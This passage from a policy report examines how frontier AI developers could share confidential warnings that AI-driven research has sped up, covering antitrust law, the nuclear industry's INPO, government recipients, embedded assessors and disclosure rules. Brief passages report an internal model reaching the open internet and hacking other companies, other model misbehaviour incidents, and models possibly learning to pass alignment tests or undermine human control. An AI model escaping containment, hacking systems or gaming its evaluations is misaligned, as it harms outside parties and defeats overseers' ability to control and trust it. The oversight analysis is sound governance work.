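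In this example, the harmful report is one of *no* speedup. Regular monthly reports make silence easier to detect, but competitors can also learn from them when they can relax. For antitrust purposes, members should send those reports only to the intermediary and never receive one another's low figures.

A warning of a large speedup is more likely to make rivals hurry, which safety researchers fear but antitrust law generally treats as healthy competition. Safety researchers want rivals to delay releases instead, but such delays worry antitrust lawyers. Developers could therefore have trouble defending a warning system by showing that it led to delays.

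### What the agencies have said

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint policy statement in April 2014 saying that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The agencies expected to judge such sharing under the rule of reason. They said it rarely raises antitrust concerns because threat data is usually technical and very different from current prices or business plans. They cited a letter from 2000 in which the Justice Department had declined to challenge an information exchange among electricity companies.

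The 2014 statement helps AI developers when they share jailbreaks or signs of theft. It may count against a warning that AI research is speeding up, because the pace of a company's research is much closer to a business plan than a malicious address is.

Two other sets of guidance would have been more useful, but the agencies have withdrawn both. The first, for health care, described a safety zone, meaning conditions under which the agencies would normally not challenge an exchange of prices or costs. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to draw on at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of it, and it had to be impossible to identify any provider's figures.

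An average of six developers' speedup factors from the previous quarter might meet those conditions, if each developer counted equally and recipients could not work out any one company's figure. An alarm triggered when one member's speedup factor passes 2 would not meet them, because it depends on a single company and must be recent to be useful. Exchanges outside the zone were not automatically illegal. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so it no longer protects even the average.

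The second set was the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, from 2000. They explained how the agencies would analyze joint projects and included a safety zone for some joint research. They also described sharing aggregate data as less worrying than sharing individual companies' data, and sharing old information as less worrying than sharing current plans. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policy and did not reflect later case law. Felstead thinks the FTC may be willing to write new ones because its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted against the withdrawal.

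By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work among AI developers, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued the new guidance yet.

European law similarly distinguishes useful cooperation from collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes an EU regulation on joint research, according to which the benefits should be greatest when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Developers that swap speedup factors are not doing research together, so the regulation would probably give them little protection.

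### From a warning to a slowdown

A developer that tells competitors its speedup factor has passed 2 is giving them information. If it also proposes that they all slow down, it is inviting them to restrict what they produce, and courts ordinarily condemn such an agreement *per se*. Felstead applies this distinction to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table adapts his analysis to a speedup trigger and adds the first row.

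| What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One sends a warning, and nobody discusses a response | Moderate. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. |
| Each decides on its own whether to pause | Low for the decision itself, because Section 1 requires an agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Serious, though easier to defend than a direct agreement |
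| All promise one another to pause when any member reaches 2 | Highest. A court might find it illegal *per se*. |

The second and fourth rows can look alike to an outsider. If five developers received an alarm on Monday and all delayed their models on Friday, a customer could argue that they had secretly agreed to do so. A court would want more evidence than similar behavior, but a private exchange just before the delays would be a good place to look for it.

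Safety may not be an adequate defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and courts may not exempt an industry because competition there is unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a developer's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

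Courts do not always apply the *per se* rule, either. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits that the NCAA, the college sports association, had placed on televised football, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its competitors. Developers could argue that safe AI research also needs some shared limits. That argument would be new, though, and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

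This conflicts with the economics of AI races. Race models suggest that warnings are safest among developers that have already agreed how to respond, but that agreement is also the part most likely to be illegal. Felstead similarly argues that the features that would make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating) would also prove that an agreement existed.

OpenAI's charter raises a small version of the problem. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and an acceleration warning could provide the evidence for this. The decision to stop competing might be OpenAI's alone, but Felstead notes that assisting the other project presumably requires that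 project's consent, and therefore perhaps an agreement.

Until the law changes, a center should issue warnings without coordinating how members respond. Its contract can permit members to use a warning when they decide whether to delay a training run, but should not require or reward a delay. Members should not discuss their release dates at the center, and each should record its own reasons for whatever it does. These precautions reduce the legal risk but also reduce safety somewhat, because a developer that cannot ask whether its rivals will slow down has less reason to slow down itself.

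### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace six days earlier. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claim.

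Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can reach the same view after reading the same news. Confidential warnings might give plaintiffs stronger evidence. Plaintiffs could ask a court to order the center to hand over its warnings, then compare their dates with those of each company's decisions. The center could not avoid this by deleting warnings after a year, because it would have to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expected a lawsuit.

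Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right about different activities. Developers already share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Felstead suspects the two companies left out unreleased models partly because they feared regulators. Talks about slowing development together carry much more legal risk, and a company would have good reason to want protection first.

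In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI and antitrust. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption would suit a system that only sends warnings, but it would do much less for a joint slowdown, because it cannot stop customers or states from suing.

### Which protection to seek

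The possible remedies differ mainly in whom they would stop from suing.

| Remedy | Protection | Weakness for an acceleration warning |
|---|---|---|
| New statute modeled on the 2015 Act | Could block antitrust and other lawsuits and keep warnings out of public records | Slow to pass, and Congress may let it lapse |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason; plaintiffs recover only actual damages | Covers joint research, and excludes agreements to restrict output |
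| Agency guidance | Shows how the Justice Department and FTC would treat such exchanges | Does not bind courts, states or customers |
| Business review letter | States whether the Justice Department intends to challenge one specific plan | The same, and the letter is public |
| Government-convened agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defense against antitrust lawsuits for approved actions | Officials must sponsor and supervise it |

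The second remedy already exists, and it limits damages for companies in a joint research venture that notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement. The limit might cover a center's work on shared ways of measuring AI research speedup, but it is less clear that the warnings themselves would count as joint research. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the law to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit.

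A business review letter is the most practical first step. The developers could submit the center's rules, the wording of the alarm and the list of recipients without disclosing any speedup factors. The Justice Department would then say whether it intended to challenge the plan. It can expedite its reviews, as in March 2020, when it and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests about the pandemic within seven days. A favorable letter would not stop a private lawsuit, but it would reassure company lawyers and might help persuade a court that the exchange had a legitimate purpose.

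Government-convened talks would offer broader legal protection. The Defense Production Act lets the president bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements for national defense. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Such an agreement might cover a slowdown as well as a warning, if the government decided that AI research speedup was a matter of national defense. But developers would have to accept officials in their meetings, which would remove much of the separation from government that makes a member-run center attractive.

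In the longer run, a statute is the only remedy on the list that could protect the whole exchange. It could be narrow. A workable safe harbor for acceleration warnings might contain these terms:

- It covers a speedup factor, the evidence for it and AI's estimated share of the gain, as well as precautions recommended in response.
- It applies only when a developer sends the information through an approved intermediary, for a listed safety or security purpose.
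- It excludes prices, customers, launch dates and research methods.
- It bars agencies from using a voluntary warning to punish the sender, but does not protect misconduct that they discover by other means.
- It continues to protect warnings already sent if Congress lets the law expire.

This safe harbor would protect a company that warns others "our speedup factor passed 2", but would deliberately not protect a proposal that they all slow down. Felstead thinks the cleanest way to handle such proposals would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear, but Congress would have to choose the thresholds.

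## Deciding who acts on a warning and what the public learns

A bank that receives an attacker's address can block it within minutes. A developer that learns "at least one member has reached 2, and none has reached 3" has nothing to block, because the cause is legitimate research inside another company. The developer can tighten its own precautions, but the company whose research has sped up is best placed to reduce the danger. A center for AI developers therefore needs a set of responses for recipients and some way to put pressure on the sender.

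### From rechecking figures to pausing a training run

Recipients should begin with steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, because many warnings will be wrong. If members warn whenever there is at least a 25 percent chance that the speedup factor exceeds 2, up to three in four borderline warnings will be false alarms.

| Response | What the developer does | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|
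| Recheck its own figures | Repeats its latest speedup estimate, including unreleased models | The center, through the membership contract |
| Strengthen oversight | Requires human approval for more experiments, limits AI agents' permissions and watches for theft | Its managers or board; the center can recommend it |
| Brief the government | Explains its own position to named officials | In most cases nobody, unless Congress passes a law or the president uses emergency powers |
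| Pause a training run or delay a release | Stops until it has met a stated condition | Its chief executive or board; a government would need a legal power that fits |

Developers use similar tools in their research, so if one has doubled its pace, another may be close to the same speedup without noticing. The center could require every member to repeat its estimate within two weeks of an alarm and send the result only to the center.

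How much oversight a company that receives a warning should add depends on its own research. Suppose AI agents at one company design 1,000 experiments a week and its staff have time to review 200. If the agents begin to design 2,000, the reviewed share falls from 20 percent to 10 percent. The company can restore the original share by doubling the reviewers' time or halving the number of experiments. Falling below an agreed share would be a better reason to pause than a rival's speedup factor, because it means the company's own staff are no longer keeping up.

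A chief executive briefing the government may discuss the company's own research but may not repeat an alarm labeled RED. If members want officials to know about the alarm, the center has to name those officials as recipients.

Companies have already slowed down for safety without any warning system. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. OpenAI also has a safety committee with the authority to delay a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called this encouraging but lacked details about when and why the committee had acted.

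Companies could keep using their chips during a pause. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that developers and the government agree on thresholds for severe risk. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The report also argues that concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the likely speedup to compromise. Someone who expects an early plateau gives up little by agreeing to a limit they think nobody will reach.

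### How nuclear operators put pressure on one another

American nuclear operators judge one another's plants through a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members act on confidential findings about a fellow member's conduct, which banks in FS-ISAC seldom have to do. Utility chief executives founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They did so before the president's commission on the accident released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

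Experts from INPO and other power companies review each plant about every two years. About 13,000 experts had taken part, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO also collects data between visits so companies can compare their plants with the rest of the industry. When INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

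Chief executives personally receive the results of the plant evaluations. They must also attend a meeting where executives of poorly performing plants answer for those results, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, but less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

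If private criticism is not enough, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research center, INPO's pressure can lead to changes of leadership or even a shutdown, and its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

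Operators accept this pressure because an accident at one plant harms them all, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the NRC, attributes this shared interest to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes operators help pay for a serious accident at any of their plants. He adds that insurance would be nearly impossible to buy for a plant outside INPO.

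Claims Journal credits INPO's success to the chief executives and the private reviews, not to federal authority, penalties or public embarrassment. That explanation is hard to test, because INPO has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant. Much of the praise comes from the industry, and outsiders cannot check it because the reviews are confidential.

| Source of INPO's force | Nuclear power | AI developers |
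|---|---|---|
| Shared losses | Operators help to pay for one another's serious accidents | No comparable law, though a disaster would probably bring stricter rules for everyone |
| Chief executives | They must attend a meeting on plant evaluations | Six companies have agreed to meet regularly about standards, but not about one another's results |
| Inspection | INPO staff and peers visit every plant | Outside assessors work inside some companies |
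| Insurance | Ratings affect premiums | No established equivalent |
| A regulator | The NRC can close a plant | No federal agency licenses frontier models |

Insurance would be the hardest of these to copy. Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A company of that size would hardly change its research plans to save on an ordinary premium. Shared liability on the Price-Anderson model would give a much stronger incentive, but only Congress could create it.

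Competition is another difficulty. Wolak and Taylor consider INPO's monitoring comprehensive but argue that changes in the electricity industry's structure have created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances. AI developers compete far more directly than most utilities do. A utility reveals little of commercial value when a rival's engineer inspects its pumps, but an OpenAI researcher who inspected Anthropic's experiments would learn how to improve OpenAI's models. AI developers would therefore need outside assessors instead of the peer reviewers INPO uses.

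Those assessors would also have less to measure against than experienced nuclear operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on companies' alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to pass them. A center could start with narrower questions that have clear answers, such as whether people actually approve experiments when company policy requires it.

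INPO's two-year cycle would be much too slow, since a developer with a speedup factor of 2 would make what used to be four years of progress between visits. INPO's meeting of chief executives is easier to copy. Each quarter, the center could ask the head of any company above the trigger to explain its precautions to an assessor and, if the sender had agreed to be named, to the other chief executives. They could criticize the company's oversight of AI agents, but for antitrust reasons they would have to avoid discussing release dates or a joint slowdown. If the company ignored the criticism, the center could write to its board.

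### Which officials should receive a warning

Sending warnings only to peers is simplest and would probably produce the most candid reports. But developers cannot close an export route, protect a power grid or decide how much risk the public should bear. The Institute for Progress argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a large shift of resources across companies and government.

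| Recipient | What it could do with a warning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Peers only | Tighten their own precautions at once | Nobody with public authority knows |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Examine the evidence and advise senior officials | It cannot order a pause, and its department also controls exports |
| AI threat fusion center | Compare the warning with intelligence on thieves and hostile states | It is only a proposal, and it concerns misuse |
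| Foreign AI institutes | Prepare their own governments and compare measurements | More copies could leak, and some governments have developers of their own to promote |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the most natural government recipient of these warnings, because it has technical staff and already works with developers voluntarily. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. CAISI could also place staff inside frontier developers, so it wouldn't have to wait for a company to report a speedup.

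CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls on AI, both belong to the Department of Commerce. The Institute for Progress counts this as an advantage because the two can share expertise, but a developer may see the same problem that utilities see in the tie between E-ISAC and NERC.

That fear has some basis. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes officials and the company making up the rules as they went along. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented. Developers would be more willing to send a voluntary warning if a written rule barred CAISI from passing it to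 the export office, except in a defined emergency.

Hersman responds to the June dispute by proposing an AI threat fusion center, where government and companies would regularly combine what they know about dangerous uses of AI. Companies understand their models, but much of the information about who might misuse them is classified. She is especially concerned about biological weapons, because companies and government have an established channel for cyberattacks but not for biological threats. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has similarly proposed a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

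If a developer's research sped up sharply, intelligence officers at a fusion center could check whether foreign spies had begun to target the company and tell it what to look for, which CAISI could not easily do alone. The officers would not need to know how the company achieved the speedup. A center built around misuse would be less suited to judging whether a twofold speedup was real, so an assessor should check the warning before the center receives it.

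Foreign institutes have a good claim to some notice, since fast progress in California would also affect people in London and Tokyo. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on ways to verify agreements. They could do this without secret figures. The alarm and the highest band would be enough for an institute to alert its own government, and a sender could agree to share more with a particular institute that tests its models.

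### What the law and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

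The duty concerns risk rather than speed. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways the law lists. If a developer's research had doubled in pace but its staff still judged the chance of such an incident to be low, the developer could truthfully report a low risk in its summary and never mention the doubling. Something like this could happen in practice, since METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

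A speedup that began just after one summary might also go unreported for three months, and SB 53 gives the office no power to order a pause. The Institute for Progress notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research. It adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

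Two bills in Congress would go further. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have developers send the Department of Commerce confidential reports summarizing the catastrophic risks of internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control and some kinds of deception as critical incidents, but not a speedup in AI research.

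The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer, because it would require a report on an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the clause applies to what a model does "when unprompted", which could exclude the ordinary case in which staff tell it to run experiments. A small change of wording would fix this. If Congress does not pass the bills before its session ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

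At the federal level, developers have so far made promises instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord asks of companies:

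- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord does not require them to disclose a speedup, warn one another or pause. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished job.

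The board committees are still the obvious place for a center to send a complaint that a chief executive has ignored, much as INPO goes to a utility's board. The center's contract would have to name the committee as a recipient, because the accord does not mention such complaints.

The government also has a voluntary framework for highly capable models. According to the Center for American Progress, it completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about not knowing what was expected of them, and that models used only inside companies remained a blind spot.

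### Developers outside the group

Any center based on the Frontier Model Forum would leave out important developers. The Forum does not include xAI, which signed the White House accord, or younger companies such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which did not. Two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, also did not sign the accord. The center could admit any developer that accepts an assessor and the limited-use agreement, whatever its size. Developers that refuse could still receive the recommended precautions.

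Chinese developers are a harder case. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are about eight months behind the frontier. If every American developer paused for three months and the others kept going at the old pace, the gap would shrink to about five months. That would be a serious loss for the Americans, but they would still be ahead. At the same pace, a pause of about eight months would erase their lead.

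A speedup has the opposite effect. If the leader doubles its pace and its Chinese rivals do not, the gap grows from eight months of progress to 20 within a year, measured at the old pace. In the race models, a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up or take more risks, depending partly on how hostile the two sides are. An American center should therefore not send its alarm directly to Chinese companies. They could use it to guess which American methods to steal, and they would not have promised anything about how they use it.

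Governments are better placed to handle that exchange. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing dialogue between the United States and China to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also recommends that American intelligence agencies watch for signs that Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk. A warning about a Chinese speedup would probably reach American developers through those agencies, if officials could remove enough classified detail to pass it on. A fusion center would be a sensible place to do so.

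### Warnings from embedded assessors

A company's executives may have good commercial reasons to hold back a warning, or they may disagree with the staff who raise it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An embedded assessor offers a way around this problem, because it can see the company's figures without working for its managers.

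Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and so should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

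METR can publish its results, but publishing them is not the same as sending a warning. A speedup factor is non-public until someone publishes it, so Anthropic's redaction rights, read literally, would have let it remove the main finding of the October assessment. Anthropic did not do so, and if it had, METR could have disclosed the redaction, so readers would at least have known that something was missing.

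Publication can also be quick. METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29 and published a week later, but both the assessment and the report were planned. The published terms don't require METR to alert other developers or the government if it sees the pace rise sharply in February.

A center could fill the gap with a few clauses in its own contract:

- The assessor must tell the center when its estimate meets the trigger, whether or not the company agrees.
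- The company has five working days to comment and may attach its own estimate.
- It may remove research methods from the message, but not the speedup factor, the range or the assessor's confidence.
- It may not end the assessor's access within six months of a warning, except for serious misconduct.

Suppose the assessor's estimate is 2.3 and the company's is 1.8. The center would receive both figures and the reasons for the difference. If its analysts found the assessor more convincing, they could issue the alarm without naming the company or revealing that it had objected. The company would no longer be able to block the alarm, but most of its confidential information would stay private.

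Assessors who work at several developers would be an attractive target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information was taken, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access.

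### Reasons for secrecy, and against it

People are more candid when their words will not be published. Ellis, a former president of INPO, lists both "tough language" and confidentiality among the reasons its reviews are effective. A developer might likewise admit to a center, but not to the public, that its staff no longer understand some of their AI agents' experiments.

Security is another reason to keep warnings confidential. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Public warnings may also make rivals speed up, as Ding's model predicts, while a confidential report to an intermediary gives them less to react to.

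However, the public has to trust a judgment it cannot check. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, especially when experts disagree about how to measure the risk. Her argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear power, where engineers broadly agree on what causes accidents. If six companies and a few assessors privately settle on a poor measure of AI research speedup, no outside researcher will be able to point out the mistake.

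Outsiders are already reaching different conclusions from insiders. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Both conclusions could be reasonable given the data each group had. A legislator who relied on the independent figures would have seen no reason to act quickly.

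Insiders can also profit from what they know. An executive who learns that a developer has tripled its pace of research could buy shares in a chipmaker before the news is public. The center's contract should forbid recipients to trade on an alarm, but someone who tipped off a friend would be hard to catch. The Institute for Progress raises a larger concern, that a widening gap between a company's internal models and those the public can use might give that company a great deal of power. Secrecy would make such a gap harder to notice.

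Confidential sharing might reduce what companies publish. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speedup in November. If a center had existed, Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that a private report was enough. There is no direct evidence that this would happen, and a company could both report privately and publish. But a confidential channel gives a company that is reluctant to publish a respectable excuse not to, so the center should make it a rule that a private warning does not replace any public disclosure the company has promised.

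The Institute for Progress mostly favors openness. It recommends that developers voluntarily publish how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models are improving and how their internal models compare with public ones. It considers commercial and geopolitical worries "manageable", because most frontier developers in the United States and China probably already know the industry-wide technical facts. It thinks the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. However, it would keep some details of new breakthroughs private, and it does not want a law forcing companies to publish these metrics. Its proposed public mandates cover risk management instead.

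This argument is persuasive for headline figures but less so for the evidence behind them. Rivals may not know how a particular company achieved its gains, which is why Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. The voluntary approach also has a weakness, because the company with the most surprising speedup has the strongest reason not to disclose it. A center with assessors could obtain that company's figure even if the company would not volunteer it.

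### What to publish, and when

Several arrangements would keep the sensitive evidence private without leaving the public uninformed.

| Arrangement | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public headline, private evidence | The speedup factor and range, soon after an assessor has checked them | Readers cannot test the reasoning, and rivals learn of the speedup at once |
| Delayed release | The alarm, after a fixed period | The news may be out of date when it arrives |
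| Publication above a threshold | Nothing at a factor of 2, for example, but an announcement at 3 | Companies have a reason to keep their estimates just below 3 |
| Whistleblower protection | What an employee chooses to report | It depends on someone taking a personal risk |

METR's report on Anthropic is an example of publishing the main conclusion while keeping the evidence private. A verdict from an outside evaluator is much more useful than silence, even if, as Brinsa complains, the public "got the verdict without the evidence". This approach works best when the evaluator can say what is missing, as METR could.

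Delaying publication needs more care here than with bank attacks, because the warning is about the speed of research. If research is moving at twice its old pace, a three-month delay hides what would once have been six months of progress. At four times the old pace, it hides a year's worth. The center could instead publish after a fixed amount of progress, such as six months' worth at the old pace. The delay would be three months if research were moving twice as fast and six weeks if it were moving four times as fast.

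The center could combine this rule with a threshold. Between 2 and 3, it would warn its members and CAISI and publish later. Above 3, it would tell the public within days, because the danger would be too large to leave to a few companies and officials. An announcement at that level might well make rivals hurry, which is a reason to require the precautions beforehand but not a good reason to keep the public out of the decision.

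Whistleblower protection is for cases where a company, and perhaps its assessor, hides something. The Institute for Progress says that SB 53 could protect an employee who reasonably believes that automated research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report security flaws in AI systems, breaches of the law, or AI risks that threaten the country's security or people's health and safety. An engineer who knows only that research has become three times as fast may not be protected under either. Members could protect that engineer without waiting for Congress by promising not to punish staff who report a suspected speedup to the center.

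Under these rules, the center might publish a quarterly notice like this: "Between October and December, at least one member's speedup factor reached 2, and none reached 3. Outside assessors checked the estimate. We issued one alarm and have not withdrawn it." The notice names no company and describes no method, but a journalist could ask each developer how it had responded, and a congressional committee could summon all six.
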